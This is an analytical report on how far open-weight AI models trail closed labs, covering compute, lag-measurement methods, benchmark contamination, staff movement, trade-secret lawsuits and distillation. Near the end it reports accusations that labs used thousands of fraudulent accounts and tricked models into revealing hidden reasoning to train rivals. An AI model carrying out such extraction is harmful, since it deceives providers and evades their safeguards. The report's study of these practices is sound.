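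Five months after Meta, DeepSeek produced a better model with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would account for a factor of only 2.6 in five months. Better methods can evidently give one company a large advantage over another at the same date. But Meta could also have used a mixture of experts, which researchers had been publishing on for years. It chose a conventional design because that was more stable to train. Much of DeepSeek's advantage over Meta came from making a known but difficult technique work at a large scale.

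### Whether the leaders had a decisive secret

Many people took V3 and R1 as proof that the closed labs had no important secrets. The origins of DeepSeek's methods support this view. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations that DeepSeek used to train V3 on text, only 5 of which came from DeepSeek. The other 12 were available to any lab that read the literature. DeepSeek's share may be even smaller, since developers tend to cite their own work.

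R1 is a better test than V3 of whether undisclosed methods explain the closed labs' lead, because o1 relied on a method that OpenAI had not published. On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This acknowledgment went against OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company was selling o1 as something nobody else had. He also wrote that people were exaggerating the cost difference, a claim that served OpenAI's interest.

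DeepSeek worked out its method independently, but OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and had shown o1's scores rising with more training. So DeepSeek only had to find out how to carry out the idea, not whether it was worth pursuing. R1 came four months after the announcement, and Cloutier and colleagues put it 12.1 points below o1 on their tests for reasoning models. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first release. OpenAI's undisclosed method therefore gave it a lead, but only for months.

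The release of V3 and R1 doesn't rule out that the closed labs had further undisclosed methods in early 2025. A lab that had privately improved its recipe since GPT-4o would have had no reason to publish the improvement, and outsiders could not have learned of it from a follower matching GPT-4o.

### Amodei's cost curve

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3 fitted a cost curve falling about fourfold a year. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best model at the time, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He also thought V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of 2 in compute, and called that estimate generous to DeepSeek.

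If Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits his description, V3's training run was 5.4 times cheaper. A cost that falls fourfold a year would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, and allowing for V3's weaker performance doubles that to between 4.5 and 6.3. On these numbers V3 was on trend. Without the allowance it was well ahead, so the argument depends heavily on how much worse V3 was.

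DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet had mixed results. Sonnet fixed 50.8 per cent of the problems in a software-engineering test and V3 fixed 42.0 per cent, but on AIME V3 scored 39.2 and Sonnet 16.0. Amodei also cited Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders can't check. He was defending export controls too, and investors in Anthropic had just seen a competitor offer something similar for much less. His figure for Sonnet's cost is still valuable because it is one of the few costs a closed lab has disclosed for a single training run, and it is far below the billions in the headlines.

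If Amodei was right about the trend, the leading labs were improving their methods at about the same rate as DeepSeek. He acknowledged that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings, but this would also be expected if closed labs had made similar savings and kept them private.

### The chips behind the run

In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and a large number of weaker H20s, some still on order. It put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates. Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000 but said he couldn't be sure of it. He thought it would put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the main American labs in number of chips.

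V3's published hours are consistent with the estimate but don't support it. A company with 10,000 H800s has 88 million chip hours a year, of which V3's run would have used about 3 per cent. Even the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek acknowledged could supply 18 million hours a year, over six times what V3 used. So DeepSeek could have used several times as much compute on experiments as on the model it released, even if it had no other chips.

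A large chip fleet wouldn't make V3 any less efficient, since the number of operations needed to train it depends on its size and its data. But if DeepSeek needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to find a recipe that then ran for $5.6 million, a rival with only $5.6 million couldn't have found it, and scale mattered because it supplied the compute for research. After DeepSeek published the recipe, a rival could reuse it without paying for most of the experiments behind it.

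### How much DeepSeek could have copied

OpenAI, and later Anthropic, accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include material generated by OpenAI's models. It admitted that some pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

That could have raised V3's scores, but it can't easily explain V3's advantage over Llama, since Meta was also collecting text from a web that contained many ChatGPT answers. Copying also couldn't have produced R1-Zero's gains in any simple way. The model was rewarded for correct answers, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was little of it to copy. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, argues more generally that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error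 and can't come from distillation alone.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can audit its data, so the only source is the company's own account. But others can check the design and the reinforcement-learning procedure, and these are enough to explain most of the savings. Copying may have helped with scores, but it doesn't look like the main cause of the low cost.

People also picked V3 and R1 as a case because they succeeded. Many developers could read the same papers, and most did not match GPT-4o for $5.6 million. DeepSeek's success shows that published methods and a modest final training run were enough for one company in late 2024, which refutes the claim that nobody could get close without a closed lab's secrets. It can't show how much of the result came from DeepSeek's skill, chips or luck, because no one knows how the same team would have done with a different budget.

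### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's next major version, V4, is a limited second case, with the company further behind in compute. The largest V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2026). The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. At V3's speed per chip, the training would take about 7.9 million H800 hours and cost about $16 million at $2 an hour.

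A threefold increase in compute is small for the roughly year and a half between the two models. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or around elevenfold over that time. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's summary page, used about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro. That ratio probably exaggerates the gap in usable compute, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is inefficient for its size. The V4 figure also leaves out reinforcement learning, which may be a much larger share of the total than it was for R1.

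DeepSeek made up some of the difference with further savings. V4 compresses its stored record of earlier text much more heavily than V3 did. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and a tenth of the memory for that record. DeepSeek was still borrowing methods as well as inventing them, and adopted Muon, a training algorithm that outside researchers had published. After training on text, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them all to teach a single model.

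DeepSeek tested one of its schemes for spreading a model's experts across processors, using both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The scheme ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. These speeds are for running a finished model or generating practice answers for training, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on Chinese hardware.

DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models. The company has an interest in giving a short estimate, though it does concede that the model is behind. The gap was longer on work that takes many steps, such as coding with tools. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5. V4's report also includes a comparison with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Cloutier and colleagues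 date to 4.8 months after Opus 4.5. V4-Pro was therefore at least about five months behind Opus 4.5 and still hadn't caught up. It also trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge, where R1 had been weakest against o1.

Even a six-month lag is short for a company this far behind in compute. Six months corresponds to about a 4-fold gap in effective compute if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about a 7-fold gap if it grows 50-fold. Better methods or copying may explain the short lag, but the leaders may also have used less compute than Grok 4's total suggests, or the tests may have overstated DeepSeek's abilities. Cloutier and colleagues, who ran their own benchmarks on R1, wrote that nobody had used it for economically valuable work.

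## How many months open models trail closed ones

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro appeared to match closed models that were only two months old. The method of estimating the lag matters because two months and eight months support quite different conclusions about how much the closed labs know.

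### From a score to a number of months

To measure a lag, an evaluator takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a set of hard tests, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, so a jump in the best closed score doesn't immediately lengthen it. The lag grows only as months pass without an open model matching the new score.

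The measured lag also depends on the end date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts to the day each open model's weights came out. By that count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November but 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had replaced it. An average over every day is therefore longer than an average over release days, by about half the time between releases. If a new leading open model came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind at launch, the daily average would be 94 days.

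Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its capabilities index and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of its benchmark scores, and treated the two models as level if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

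That rule favors the trailing models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so the rule could well count them as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, a bigger change than the rise from three to four since the earlier period. The average gap of 8 points also fits the six-month figure better, because at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

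### Seven lags for one model

Several organisations tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, so it is a good model for comparing their testing methods. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covered only cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in the long attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

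CAISI combines tests from several fields using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and scales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4-Pro would succeed about once in 15 attempts.

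CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this method to GLM-5.2 and quoted the developer's own claim. (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.) The table compares these results with the others.

| Who measured | Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Its own choice of coding tests | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
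| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Tests from four fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four tests of long tasks with tools | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement over the gap arises because developers can see some tests and not others. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI found that V4-Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 78. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, and open-weight developers seem to do so more. CAISI says it fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked those that made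 the American lead look largest.

Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. They divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. They rejected a threshold if a model missing from the results would probably have crossed it first. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and they overruled it in some cases. The remaining measurements, about 110 in total, gave a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

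Some biases in private tests favor closed models. To keep questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Ihle and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests they used, which may have inflated the closed models' scores. The true lag on private tests could therefore be shorter than eight to ten months. But CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own servers, checked its setup against one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

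On 1 September 2026, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that labs can't train on most of it, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores on the rebuilt index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rebuild accounts for only part of the wider gap, because Fable 5.2 is also newer and stronger than September's closed leader.

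Release dates also don't show how long a lab holds a finished model before releasing it. The lag between training runs equals the lag between releases, plus the closed lab's delay, minus the open developer's delay. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 days for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure assumes that Anthropic finished training the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February 2026. With a 114-day delay for the closed lab and a one-month delay for the open developer, a four-month lag between releases means nearly seven months between training runs. Epoch AI points out that closed labs may also never release some of their best models, which would make the published lag too short.

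### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. An era begins when a closed lab jumps ahead by doing something new, and it ends after others have worked out how and closed the gap. The researchers chose new tests for each era because old tests stop separating the best models, and they set the best score to 100.

In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in July 2024, about 17 months after that model came out. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, and DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up 8.5 months later. The third era, of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 overtook it 4.8 months later.

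Three eras is a small sample, and the last figure depends on which model marks the start of the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from it, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 17 days later, and it scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and by that count the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The measure also leaves out the leaders' progress in the meantime. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which beat Opus 4.5, Anthropic was two versions further on, having released Opus 4.7 four days earlier.

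A different extrapolation has already failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. He doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

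Headlines about a closing gap often refer to test scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind the leader on LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Scores get closer together as models approach the top of a test, so a percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, V4-Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent.

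Whether the lag is shrinking or growing depends on the tests. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose by a month. Nearly all the independent estimates since late 2024 have fallen between two and ten months.

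### What a short lag says about methods and scale

If methods spread quickly, we would expect a short lag. But a steady shortage of compute would also produce a steady lag, and open developers seem to have had such a shortage. The compute gap between R1 and o1 was roughly tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025 used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that GPT-5, released two weeks later, used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 14 times as much. The figures for the closed models are speculative.

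If methods were equal and compute grew at the rates used earlier, a 10- to 14-fold compute gap would mean a lag of roughly 7 to 12 months. Compute alone could therefore explain the eight to ten months that Ihle and colleagues found on private tests. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is shorter than that range, which could be because followers used compute better or copied closed models. The less one trusts public tests, the less copying or clever engineering is needed to explain the lag. Either lag could arise without closed labs having a large secret, but neither rules one out, because followers could make up for missing methods by training on the closed models' outputs.

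If methods explain the lead, the lag should rise when a closed lab introduces a new technique, then fall to little more than the length of a training run once others have learned it. If compute explains the lead, the lag should fall only to the level that the compute gap implies. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. But the lag has not settled near zero between techniques, even though DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning in January 2025, and published methods can't explain the lag that remains.

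In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest gains yet in cyber ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on 20. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. If open models match the April jump without much more compute, that would support the view that methods made the jump possible.

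Models trained with similar compute by different labs offer a more direct comparison. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which it trained with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same amount Alibaba used for Qwen3. It scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and Qwen3 scored 145.8. OpenAI could use any undisclosed methods it had, yet its model did no better at that scale. This is only modest evidence against a large advantage from secret methods, because OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away, and the score is uncertain by several points. Amazon's Ergo is evidence against the view that scale alone explains the lead, since Amazon has far more money than Moonshot and its model trailed by nearly three times as long.

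Rented chips and distillation from closed models may both help keep the lag short, and both were restricted further in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American rules had cut Chinese labs' access to rented chips in Asia, and that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. It suggested that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months, but didn't explain how it reached that number. A longer lag in 2027 wouldn't by itself show which restriction had caused it. Comparing developers that lost chips with developers that lost access to closed models' outputs would help separate the two effects.

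## How methods and capabilities leave closed labs

An undisclosed method gives a closed lab a lead only until its rivals learn it. They may read about it in a paper, work it out once they know it is possible, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. They can also train on the closed model's answers without learning the method, which transfers some of the capability the method produced.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that these channels narrow the gap only if they help "compute-poor" labs, which have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, much more than they help compute-rich ones. Suppose a rich lab has 10 units of effective compute and a poor lab has 1. If both adopt a method that doubles effective compute, they have 20 and 2, so the gap is still tenfold. If only the poor lab adopts it, the gap falls to fivefold. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that cuts the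 poor lab's lag from ten months to seven.

A secret method held only by the rich lab widens the gap, and a poor lab that learns it only narrows the gap back to tenfold. Copying methods can therefore remove the part of a lead that comes from secrecy, but not the part that comes from compute. To get closer, a poor lab needs to find better methods than the leader's or use something the leader's compute produced.

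### Papers and reconstruction

Papers fail Epoch AI's test because everyone can read them. They may now even favour the leaders, since OpenAI and Google can read how DeepSeek compresses its record of earlier text and can download its models, but publish much less in return. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges that this doesn't measure compute, but a benefit of that size is unlikely to offset a tenfold gap.

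Outsiders can also reconstruct a result before its makers publish the details. Within seven months of the debut of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar program called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture, its loss function or DeepMind's training techniques. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The academics had recovered most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy but probably not its whole method, since Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 still made better use of its compute.

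OpenAI's o1 is the closest equivalent among language models. Rivals had clues before its launch. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning and the company's hiring of researcher Noam Brown. They say every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024. Some of the reasoning models that followed used several times less training compute.

Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks. Even if that is true, reproducing a technique is much less work than training a model that matches o1, which took DeepSeek eight and a half months. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would lengthen its head start.

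Experiments take up most of the compute even at compute-poor labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. These labs could skip most of those experiments if reconstructing a rival's methods took little compute. Some of the experiments may test the labs' own inventions, but a lab evidently can't work out how to use a rival's idea in its own model just from knowing that the idea works.

### Staff who change employer

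Researchers who change jobs can tell their new employer which experiments failed as well as which worked, and papers rarely include the failures. Some leave OpenAI for Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, while others leave universities for the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Rich companies can also hire from one another, as Meta did on a large scale, so hiring probably helps them at least as much as it helps poorer ones.

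California law makes it hard for a lab to stop former employees from taking its secrets to a competitor. In some American states, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. California rejects that argument, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden's running account of recent cases. A company there has to show that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

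xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to show this in its dispute with OpenAI. Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first engineers and, according to the complaint that PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* summarised, worked on components across all its technology. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files to his personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. It sued him in August and said that he had admitted the theft in writing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported.

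On 2 September a judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The FBI had already searched his home, car and hotel room, and prosecutors told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

xAI sued OpenAI too, over eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had not even alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or knew of its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and allowed xAI to try again. By keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI had also weakened its own case, because he never worked there and so had no chance to put its files to use.

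Lin dismissed the amended case on 15 June and did not allow another attempt. She ruled that asking a recruit about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Labs there can therefore keep asking recruits what they worked on, and a good deal of know-how presumably spreads this way.

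### What labs treat as secret in court

A company that sues over trade secrets has to describe them, so lawsuits give outsiders a rare list of what a lab wants to protect. The list in xAI's lawsuit began with the source code and architecture of its Grok model and its training and fine-tuning processes. It also included the design of its computing clusters, the cabling, power and cooling of its data centres, the prices it paid suppliers and its plans for future research. Much of the list concerns how to build and run large-scale computing infrastructure.

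The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involved only infrastructure. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied files from Google's network to a personal account. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Of the about 14,000 pages he took, 105 contained trade secrets, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

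Ding had founded a company in China to develop systems for training large models. A company document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* said that the company "just need[ed] to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. His lawyers told the jury that many Google employees and contractors could see Google's documents, and that there was no proof he had sold anything.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than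 a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

These cases suggest that labs value their engineering know-how for large clusters as well as their training techniques. That know-how counts as a method here, but it is of little use to a lab without a large cluster. The sample is biased, though, because lawsuits are about copied files, and a training idea short enough to remember may not appear in any file. xAI also had a reason to list as much as possible.

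Courts can't easily tell whether a rival used a stolen method. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court inferred that a company founded by a competitor's former chief executive had copied from that competitor, because the company showed advanced driving ability only ten weeks after an employee left the competitor. That reasoning would be risky for language models. If Anthropic really did reproduce o1's technique, it took only two weeks, and nobody has suggested that it stole anything.

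### Training on a closed model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, say 60 per cent to one word, 30 per cent to another and 10 per cent to a third. Outsiders can't train a student this way on a closed model because its interface doesn't give them these probabilities, as Nathan Lambert explained in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. They see only the word the model chose, so their student learns less from each token.

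A lab trying to catch up collects prompts, sends them to the closed model and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. These datasets have usually contained about a million prompts, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and finding good prompts is often the hardest part. The lab then has to improve the model with its own reinforcement learning.

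DeepSeek provided some of the clearest numbers on distillation when it used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. In the table, MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
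|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model came within four points of R1 on MATH but trailed it by ten on AIME and twelve on GPQA. The smallest model did well on MATH but scored only about nine points above random guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. Distillation transferred a way of solving mathematics problems much better than it transferred scientific knowledge.

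Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary just as widely. According to Epoch AI, the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI's evidence for gains across many skills is looser. The fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

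Epoch AI's guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold rests on this patchy evidence. If severalfold means a factor of 3 to 5, the remaining gap is two- to threefold, and the expected lag falls from ten months to between three and five. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on public tests in 2026, so distillation could explain the whole difference between the predicted and measured lags. But distilled models may do better on familiar tests than on real work, so the tests may overstate the gain from distillation.

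### The accusations and the replies

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of tricking OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and said the labs got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

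DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses, payment methods and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

By October Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and reporting much larger numbers of exchanges. It attributed more than 151 million between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, which would have given them real prompts with strong answers attached.

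OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and had linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In late October The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* pointed out that the report's sources were anonymous and that nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm it.

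Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba didn't respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about an earlier accusation in June. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He said distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. SenseTime was later one of the seven labs that Anthropic named.

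Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it supports export controls. In February it argued that Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models and so didn't prove that the controls had failed. But CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic also said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic to stop the copying. A company is unlikely to do that merely to support a lobbying position. The traffic was probably real, but that doesn't prove it made the Chinese models much better.

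### How much the copying helped

Lambert doubts distillation helped much. In the Interconnects post, he called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That is many times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset and enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he didn't think it was crucial, partly because a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse for reasons researchers can't predict.

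Lambert's main argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a lab has to generate practice attempts with its own model and chips. Generating them takes most of the compute. Training on answers bought from Claude, a form of distillation, can give the model a good start but can't replace this stage. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

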